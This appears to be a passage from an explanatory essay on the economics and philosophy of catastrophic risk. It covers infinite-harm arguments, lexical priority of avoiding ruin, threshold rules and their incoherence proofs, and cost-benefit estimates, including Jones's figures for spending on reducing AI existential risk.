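If η = 3.5, each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss about 316 times as large but only 100 times as rare. Each further tenfold fall then adds about three times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite. If η = 2.5, each tenfold fall makes the loss only about 32 times as large, so each adds about a third as much as the one before and the total is finite. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make the expected loss infinite.

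Nordhaus thinks the steep function is unrealistic when consumption is near zero. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is only 1 in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

We can do this by setting a floor, so that any consumption below a share m of its normal level counts as m. In the example, the expected loss is then 2 × (1 − √m) if η = 2.5, and 2 × (1/√m − 1) if η = 3.5. In these units, losing 1% of normal consumption is a loss of about 0.01.

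| Floor, as a share of normal consumption | Expected loss if η = 2.5 | Expected loss if η = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 1.98 | 198 |
| 0.0001% | 1.998 | 1,998 |
| No floor | 2 | Infinite |

At η = 2.5, lowering an already low floor hardly changes the expected loss, but at η = 3.5, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% of average income raises the expected loss, and so the value of preventing the disaster, by a factor of 11. With average income at $12,000 a year, those floors are $120 and $1.20, so the choice between them has this large effect even though hardly anyone could survive on either amount.

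Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among falls of at least about 15%, disasters that left half as much output as others were about 19 times as rare. Tails are usually described by an exponent, which was about 4.2 here, and the expected loss is infinite only if η is at least one more than the exponent. Using a more cautious exponent of 3, Nordhaus concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the expected loss to be infinite, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

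This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated exponent was only about 2.4, which lowers the threshold for η to about 3.4. The estimate is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. More importantly, every country in the data had others to trade with or receive aid from, so the records cannot show how likely the whole world is to collapse.

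Weitzman assumed a 1% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 20°C, including further effects such as the release of natural carbon stores. Nordhaus argues from 400,000 years of ice-core data that the warming could not exceed about 12°C. He adds that the theorem includes no policies. If nobody could prevent the very worst outcomes, they might make the expected loss infinite without affecting what anyone should do.

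Weitzman (2011) replied that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft conference paper, defends those ideas without assuming infinite losses. Suppose fire insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $499,800 after a fire. An optimistic adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and a pessimistic one puts it at 1 in 1,000. Someone who trusts only the optimist would value the policy at about $50 and refuse it. But someone who gives the optimist a 60% chance of being right and the pessimist 40% would value it at about $230 and should buy it. The loss from a fire is finite, but it is large enough that a 40% chance of the pessimist being right justifies buying the policy.

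This is a better argument for precaution than the dismal theorem, but it requires an estimate of how much we could lose. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, counting 12 billion people at $28 million each. At $8 million each, roughly the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using, the cost would be $96 quadrillion. Both figures leave out everyone who would have been born later.

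A finite loss also limits what prevention is worth. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that in standard expected-utility calculations, the most we should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe falls in proportion to its probability. If we multiply Posner's cost by the probability, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $336 billion, or $96 billion with the lower value per life. Counting a million years of later generations would give a vastly larger sum. The limit therefore has to come from a judgement about the value of the future, not from a formula for how steeply the harm curve rises.

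### Ten islands

A steep harm function also needs a boundary around the system, because the destroyed fraction depends on what we count as the whole. Consider the function

harm = ln(1/(1 − f))

which rises without limit as f approaches 1. The recovery formula contains the same logarithm, but here it measures how bad destruction is in itself, whatever happens afterwards.

Suppose a world consists of ten equal islands, and a disaster kills everyone on one of them. If we treat the islands as one world, f is 0.1 and the harm is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. If we calculate the harm for each island and then take the average, nine islands have zero harm and the emptied one has infinite harm, so the average is infinite. The table adds two other disasters.

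| Disaster | Counted as one world | Average over the ten islands |
|---|---|---|
| One island loses everyone | 0.105 | Infinite |
| Every island loses a tenth of its people | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Every island loses 99% of its people | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If we count harm by island, killing everyone on one island that holds a tenth of the world's people is infinitely worse than killing 99% of the people on every island. If we count by household, a fire that kills a whole household is infinitely bad because it destroys the unit completely, and if we count by person, every death is infinitely bad for the same reason. If we instead treat all life on Earth as one unit, the death of all humans is only a partial loss and no longer counts as ruin.

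Power functions have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a storm kills ten people in each of ten villages. At α = 2, the harm is 10,000 if we count one storm, 1,000 if we count ten village disasters and 100 if we count each death separately. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe as a "bunching of fatalities" but leave open whether the deaths must share a cause, a time, a place or a group.

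Only a proportional function avoids the problem. Let h(f) be the harm of destroying a fraction f. If counting one world and averaging over ten islands are to give the same answer when one island is emptied, then

h(0.1) = 1/10 × h(1) + 9/10 × h(0)

An undamaged island suffers no harm, so h(0) is zero and h(1) is ten times h(0.1). This makes destroying the whole exactly ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, which contradicts the divergence claim. Anyone who prefers a steep function therefore has to explain why one particular boundary is right.

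One possible test of ruin is whether what was lost can be replaced. New settlers could restore much of what the disaster destroyed if the people of the emptied island shared their neighbours' language and customs, but not if the island was the only home of a language. This difference matters, but it doesn't give a single boundary, because the island's northern dialect and the last person who knows the old songs are irreplaceable too. Every person is irreplaceable, so the test can lead back to the conclusion that every death is infinitely bad.

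Irreplaceability is also a matter of degree. Settlers might learn the language from a dictionary and a few hours of recordings, and they would learn it better from a thousand hours. The loss should therefore shrink gradually as the records improve, rather than jump from infinite to small at some number of hours.

Independent recovery is a more promising test because it has a factual basis. A system counts as a whole if nobody outside it could rebuild it. If the islanders have boats, people from the other nine islands can resettle the empty one, so the boundary goes around all ten. If nobody can cross the sea, each island is a separate system.

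But once we know whether and when an island can recover, we can calculate the harm without a steep function. Suppose the ten islands have a million years ahead of them and each produces a tenth of the total value flow. If neighbours resettle the empty island steadily over 50 years, the loss is ½ × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5 system-years. If nobody ever reaches it, the loss is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 system-years. If the islanders invent boats after 300 years and then take 50 years to resettle it, the loss is 0.1 × 300 + 2.5 = 32.5 system-years.

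These totals are the same whether we count the islands separately or together. They also change sensibly with the facts, since the loss is smaller if boats are invented earlier. Under the unlimited function, by contrast, someone who drew the boundary by independent recovery would have to call the loss of the isolated island infinite, even though the nine other islands continue as before and losing all ten would be exactly ten times as bad.

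## Can avoiding ruin come first, and does strong precaution need it to?

A rule that always puts avoiding ruin first is consistent, but it forbids people to accept any extra risk of ruin, however small, whatever the benefit. The two usual ways of relaxing the rule conflict with basic principles of decision-making. Strong precaution doesn't need to put avoiding ruin first, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that treats the loss as finite already supports spending hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes.

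### Ruin first, everything else second

A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Lexical priority takes its name from this method. Applied to ruin, the rule is:

Choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin. If several options tie, choose the one that is best in other ways.

The rule uses no infinite numbers, so it avoids the paradoxes of infinite harm and ranks safer options above more dangerous ones. It also fits Taleb and colleagues' advice to avoid ruin no matter what else is lost. Unlike the overtaking criterion, it requires accepting the certain and permanent loss of a thousandth of a system's value rather than a one-in-a-million chance of ruin.

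If avoiding ruin has lexical priority, any difference in the risk of ruin, however small, outweighs every other benefit. Suppose a vaccine would save a million lives a year but raise the probability of ruin by one in a trillion. With 8 billion people alive, the extra risk amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, the expected loss is about half a minute of everything humanity produces. Under lexical priority, we would still have to reject the vaccine, even if it saved a hundred times as many lives.

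Nobody can estimate the probability of ruin to the nearest trillionth, so almost every choice would depend on guesses about the last few decimal places.

### Ignoring small differences in risk

Few defenders of precaution want a rule this extreme. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) points out that most of them accept some trade-offs between a risk of catastrophe and ordinary goods. His example is research on artificial intelligence, which most people support for its benefits to medicine and road safety even if they have heard that it might lead to a catastrophe.

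One way to allow such trade-offs is to ignore differences in risk that are too small to matter. Another is to ignore any risk below a threshold. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, and he offered two proofs.

His simpler proof concerns a version close to lexical priority, in which an act with a lower chance of catastrophe is always better and two acts with the same chance are equally good. Suppose two vaccines carry the same tiny risk of catastrophe, but one works more often. That one is obviously better, yet this version ranks them equally. Lexical priority avoids this problem because other goods break the tie. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a more general form of the result and concedes that a defender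 of precaution might drop the claim that acts with equal chances of catastrophe are equally good.

Peterson's other proof is more damaging because it applies to the relaxed rule. Under that rule, if two acts could cause equally bad catastrophes, we should choose the less risky one, as long as the risks are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough. If the difference is smaller, we may consider other goods.

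To see what goes wrong, suppose a country's present policy carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin. Engineers propose 1,000 changes, each of which would save 1,000 lives a year and add one in a million to the risk. The government ignores a difference of one in a million but treats a difference of one in a thousand as large enough to require caution. It then reasons as follows:

1. Making one change is better than making none, because the change saves lives and the extra risk is too small to count.
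2. Making two changes is better than making one, for the same reason, and so on up to 1,000.
3. Making all 1,000 changes is therefore better than making none.
4. But all 1,000 changes together raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. That difference is large enough to count, so making none is better than making all of them.

The last two conclusions contradict each other. The third follows from the others by transitivity, which requires an option that beats a second one to beat everything the second one beats. A government that kept the relaxed rule but gave up transitivity could make all the changes one at a time, cancel them all, and start again. Choosing a different cut-off for small differences only changes the number of steps to the contradiction.

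Stefánsson proves that the problem is general. The relaxed rule conflicts with transitivity whenever two conditions hold:

- **Some trade-offs are acceptable.** At least some increase in the risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for a better chance of ordinary benefits.
- **Risks can add up.** Unless the catastrophe is already almost certain, its probability can rise by enough to count as a large difference.

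The second condition is hard to deny. If no increase in risk were large enough to count, the relaxed rule would never require precaution.

### Steel's reply

Peterson's original proof used a stronger assumption, that a change in the chance of ordinary outcomes can be exactly balanced by some change in the chance of a fatal one. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, rejects this because he thinks exact balancing makes no sense when people have only rough information.

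For example, a decision-maker might be able to sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence only into strong, some, minimal and merely possible. Steel asks how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become to exactly offset a better chance of an excellent result. Any answer would be arbitrary, because the categories don't measure how much worse a catastrophe is than a poor outcome.

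Steel is right about exact balance, but the contradiction doesn't depend on it. In the example, the government only has to judge that 1,000 lives a year are at least enough to offset a one-in-a-million risk, not find the number that offsets it exactly. Stefánsson replaces Peterson's assumption with this weaker one and still reaches the contradiction. He reports that Steel takes the new results to show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must reject.

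Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects to the trade-offs themselves. He argues that catastrophes belong in a separate category because no ordinary benefit, however large, can make up for them. In his view, the two kinds of value are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

Stefánsson answers that people can often compare goods that have no common measure. Suppose we rate the freedom and the pleasure in a person's life from 1 to 10. We may be unable to say whether 4 for pleasure and 6 for freedom is better than the reverse. But a life with 10 for pleasure and 2 for freedom could be at least as good as one with 2 for pleasure and 3 for freedom. The proof needs only a few clear comparisons like this one. A person who holds that no benefit could justify any extra risk can reject even those, but that leads back to lexical priority.

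### Ignoring risks below a threshold

A threshold avoids the circle. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of ruin up to 1 in 10,000 and always prefers an option within that limit to one above it. The regulator can then rank options consistently, since each is either within the limit or above it. A problem arises when the regulator divides a large decision into smaller ones.

Suppose companies ask the regulator to approve 1,000 useful farm chemicals, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk of causing ruin. Each risk is a hundredth of the threshold, so the regulator should approve each chemical. But together the chemicals carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold, so the regulator should reject the full set.

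These verdicts violate what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in every part, it is at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year.

The principle has exceptions where the parts affect each other. A person might prefer a few drinks to none on any one evening but not want to drink every evening, because the harm builds up. Two chemicals might be safe separately but dangerous when mixed. Stefánsson therefore limits the principle to cases without such effects. The contradiction remains, because the chemicals in the original example don't interact, and their separate risks still add up to more than the threshold.

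Violating this principle is less serious than circularity, but it creates a practical problem. A regulator could no longer judge a chemical when a company applied to sell it. It would have to consider together all the chemicals that anyone might ever submit, which is impossible.

A fixed budget for total risk would help. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the regulator could approve 100 of the chemicals and then stop. But if it approved them in order of application, the first 100 might be weedkillers, and the 101st might prevent a famine. The regulator would still have to weigh benefits against risks, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary, both to choose which chemicals to approve and to decide how much benefit would justify a larger budget.

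The threshold also doesn't help when every option is above it. If Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 risk this century is anywhere near correct, the world's total risk is far above 1 in 10,000 whatever a regulator does. The threshold must therefore apply to the risk that each decision adds, but people can always divide a decision into smaller ones until each adds less risk than the threshold.

### What can a defender give up?

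The proofs show that a defender can keep precaution only by giving up something else. The table lists the main choices.

| What the defender gives up | What follows |
|---|---|
| All trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods | The rule is consistent, but a one-in-a-trillion risk outweighs any benefit |
| Transitivity | A series of improvements can lead back to its starting point |
| Sub-alternative dominance | Regulators cannot safely judge risks one at a time |
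| Use of the principle where people can compare likelihoods | The principle covers only cases of much deeper ignorance |

The last choice has some appeal. Boyer-Kassem points out that Peterson's proof requires people to list the possible outcomes of each act, but precaution may matter most when they cannot. When manufacturers introduced CFCs, for example, nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer. Stefánsson accepts that his own proofs don't cover such surprises, but says nobody has yet stated a plausible and precise decision rule that does.

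The problem remains under moderate ignorance. Stewart derives similar contradictions without assuming that people can compare every pair of outcomes or say which of any two events is more likely.

Taleb and colleagues would probably choose the first row, since they oppose trade-offs where ruin is possible. But they also think people can ignore risks that are practically zero, which requires a threshold.

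Expected value avoids these contradictions by giving each small risk a small weight instead of ignoring it. With a million years at stake, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of one system-year, and a thousand such risks mean a loss of about a thousand, whether we consider them separately or together. Each change or chemical is worth accepting only if its benefit exceeds one system-year. Expected value might still be too permissive when the loss is finite.

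### What cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much stronger protection against catastrophes. They consider a ten-year US programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. The programme would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

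In their calculation, Shulman and Thornley value lives the way US government agencies do. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The table gives the calculation's main inputs, most of which Shulman and Thornley chose to be unfavourable to the programme.

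| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |
| Reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a catastrophe kills any given American | 5 in 9 |
| US population | 330 million |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million |
| Discount | 7% a year for ten years |

The programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, rounded down slightly). At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Dividing by 1.07¹⁰ to allow for the ten-year delay gives $646 billion, so the benefits exceed the costs by more than 50%.

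Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and they say it would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If we also use the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the costs.

The arithmetic is right, but the reduction in risk is a judgement, because nobody has measured how far such a programme would lower the chance of an event that has never happened. With the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third of it, which is much harder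 to believe.

The case for preparing against pandemics has firmer evidence, because a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 happens about once a century. This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that and to reduce the risk by more.

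None of these figures includes people who would be born only because a catastrophe was avoided and humanity survived. About 80% of the $646 billion, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme is therefore worth its cost even on a person-affecting view and even if Americans ignore the rest of the world.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out distant generations. They think a government that gave those generations full weight would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and would soon lose power. The same objection applies to lexical priority. In their own calculation, the benefit of greater safety has a limit. At $7 million per life, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance that every American dies is worth about $2,300.

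Their argument supports strong precaution against catastrophes, but it doesn't distinguish ruin from other disasters. On their view, a war that kills 5 billion people is equally bad whether the survivors rebuild or die out a century later. This matters for refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and repopulate the world. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they look like a poor investment unless the more distant future counts.

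Shulman and Thornley answer by counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. They think these policies together would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that gave full weight to the distant future, because the best measures come first and later ones achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, which would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. If better monitoring then halved the second, it would remove only 0.25 points, because less risk would be left.

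That argument is plausible for small budgets, but the gap between "almost as much" and "as much" can still be worth a lot. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, reducing the risk of ruin by an extra 0.01 percentage points is worth 100 system-years.

### How much to spend on one risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (GDP per capita, about $85,000).

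Safety spending may not work perfectly, so Jones models how the risk falls as people spend more. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would halve the rest. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Spending reduces what people can consume now, and each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones finds that the best share is 15.8% of GDP, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share changes with the assumptions:

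| Assumption that differs from the main case | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last row includes future people. It adds a single generation the size of the present population, with each new life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American today. Adding even this one generation nearly doubles the best share.

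Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2%. Without counting future generations, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026) reports that at the beginning of 2026 Jones still thought the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

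The 8.1% figure is the average of the best spending amounts from all the simulations, each calculated as if the true risk and the effect of spending were known. But a government has to choose one amount without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth. With the same ranges of inputs, the best single amount is roughly 10% of GDP.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how much spending would reduce AI risk. Jones has no measurements of this, so he treats a wide range of values as equally likely. The range he assumes for the initial risk also matters. When he raised its upper limit to 10%, the average best share rose from 8.1% to 20.7%.

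Jones compares his figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that a large sacrifice is politically possible but, as Jones acknowledges, not that this one was the right size.

His results also show how far finite precaution differs from lexical priority. If the initial risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be best to spend nothing on reducing it, because even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. Lexical priority would still require people to keep spending as long as another dollar lowered the risk at all.

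Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety, while 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion every year. They ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its cost, whereas Jones asks how much it would be best to spend if spending on the scale of a national economy kept reducing the risk. His much larger figure therefore depends on there being enough useful ways to spend the money.

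### A ban that pays for itself

Expected value might support a strict rule even though it doesn't give avoiding ruin absolute priority. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could destroy humanity, people should give more weight to well-grounded fears than to equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall thinks cost-benefit analysis can justify this principle as long as the possible loss is enormous but finite, though most readers see the two as rivals.

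Rendall proposes banning apocalyptic gambles outright instead of calculating the costs and benefits of each one. People often get better results by following a good rule than by trying to find the best action every time. A driver who never drives after drinking will sometimes pay for an unnecessary taxi, but drivers who judge their own fitness after each drink will cause more accidents. Rendall thinks a ban would also stop people from taking such gambles lightly.

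A ban could have better expected results than case-by-case judgement because expert risk reports can contain mistakes. Suppose experts report that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing ruin, but 1% of such reports contain a mistake that hides a risk of 1 in 1,000. The true chance is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported figure. With a million years at stake, the expected loss rises from a thousandth of a system-year to 10 system-years. An experiment that looks worthwhile on the experts' figure could therefore not be worth the risk.

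Rendall limits the ban to a few threats, since it would otherwise forbid nearly everything. These are threats where scientists understand how the harm would happen and have good evidence that one choice is more dangerous than another. Greenhouse gases and nuclear war meet this test. A government that starts a war now to prevent an imagined threat in the distant future has no such evidence, and the war may be the more dangerous choice.

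He also considers whether television broadcasts might attract aliens who destroy the Earth. We know of no mechanism and have hardly any evidence about whether visitors would be hostile or helpful, so the ban doesn't apply. He is reluctant to dismiss even this worry completely, since people may consider broadcasts safe only because they are used to them. He also thinks the physicist Arthur Compton was right to take seriously a chance of about three in a million that the atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

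Requiring a known mechanism makes the ban usable, but it leaves out dangers that nobody understands yet, as it would have left out CFCs. It also doesn't settle how likely ruin must be before an action counts as a gamble. One coal-fired power station adds almost nothing to the risk of extreme warming, but thousands add much more. Anyone who applies the ban therefore needs some limit on the total risk, and can use expected value to set that limit.

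Rendall expects the number of apocalyptic threats to grow as technology develops, which would make the ban much more restrictive. He suggests that the fault might then lie with the technology rather than the rule. That reply is reasonable when the alternative is safe, but when both options threaten ruin, people still have to compare the risks.

### One choice under four rules

To see how the main rules differ, suppose biologists have developed a soil microbe that would raise harvests for 50 years but might spread out of control and permanently end farming, and humanity with it. A government can ban the microbe or let farmers use it in sealed greenhouses only, in one region, or everywhere. Even if the government bans it, another country might release it, so the chance of ruin is never zero.

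The table assumes that humanity's future is worth a million system-years. The net value is the benefit minus the expected loss from ruin, in system-years.

| Where farmers use the microbe | Chance of ruin | Benefit | Expected loss from ruin | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 in a billion | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Sealed greenhouses | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| One region | 8 in 10 million | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
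| Everywhere | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

For the threshold rule, suppose the government ignores any risk below one in a million and then chooses the most beneficial option that remains. The four rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite harm | No answer | Every option has the same infinite expected harm |
| Lexical priority | Nowhere | This option has the lowest chance of ruin |
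| Threshold of one in a million | One region | This is the most beneficial option below the threshold |
| Finite expected value | Sealed greenhouses | This option has the highest net value |

The verdict under lexical priority would be the same even if using the microbe in greenhouses doubled the world's harvests, as long as the risk stayed at 1 in 10 million. The threshold rule is easier to manipulate. A company that wanted to sell the microbe everywhere could apply for 20 regional licences, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million. Every application would pass, although together the licences would carry the 1-in-100,000 risk that the government would have rejected in a single application.

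Rendall's ban would depend on what biologists know. If they can explain how the microbe would end farming, the government should not allow its use everywhere. The answer is less clear for greenhouses, since Rendall does not state the probability at which a risk becomes an apocalyptic gamble.

Which option has the highest expected value depends on how much is at stake. If only people alive today count, and they have an average of 50 years left, the loss from ruin is 50 system-years. The expected loss from using the microbe everywhere is then only 0.0005 system-years, so the government should allow it. The same is true for any future worth less than about 450,000 system-years. If the future is worth between about 450,000 and 5 million, greenhouses are the best choice. Above about 5 million, even greenhouses are too dangerous, and maximizing expected value leads to the same choice as lexical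 priority.
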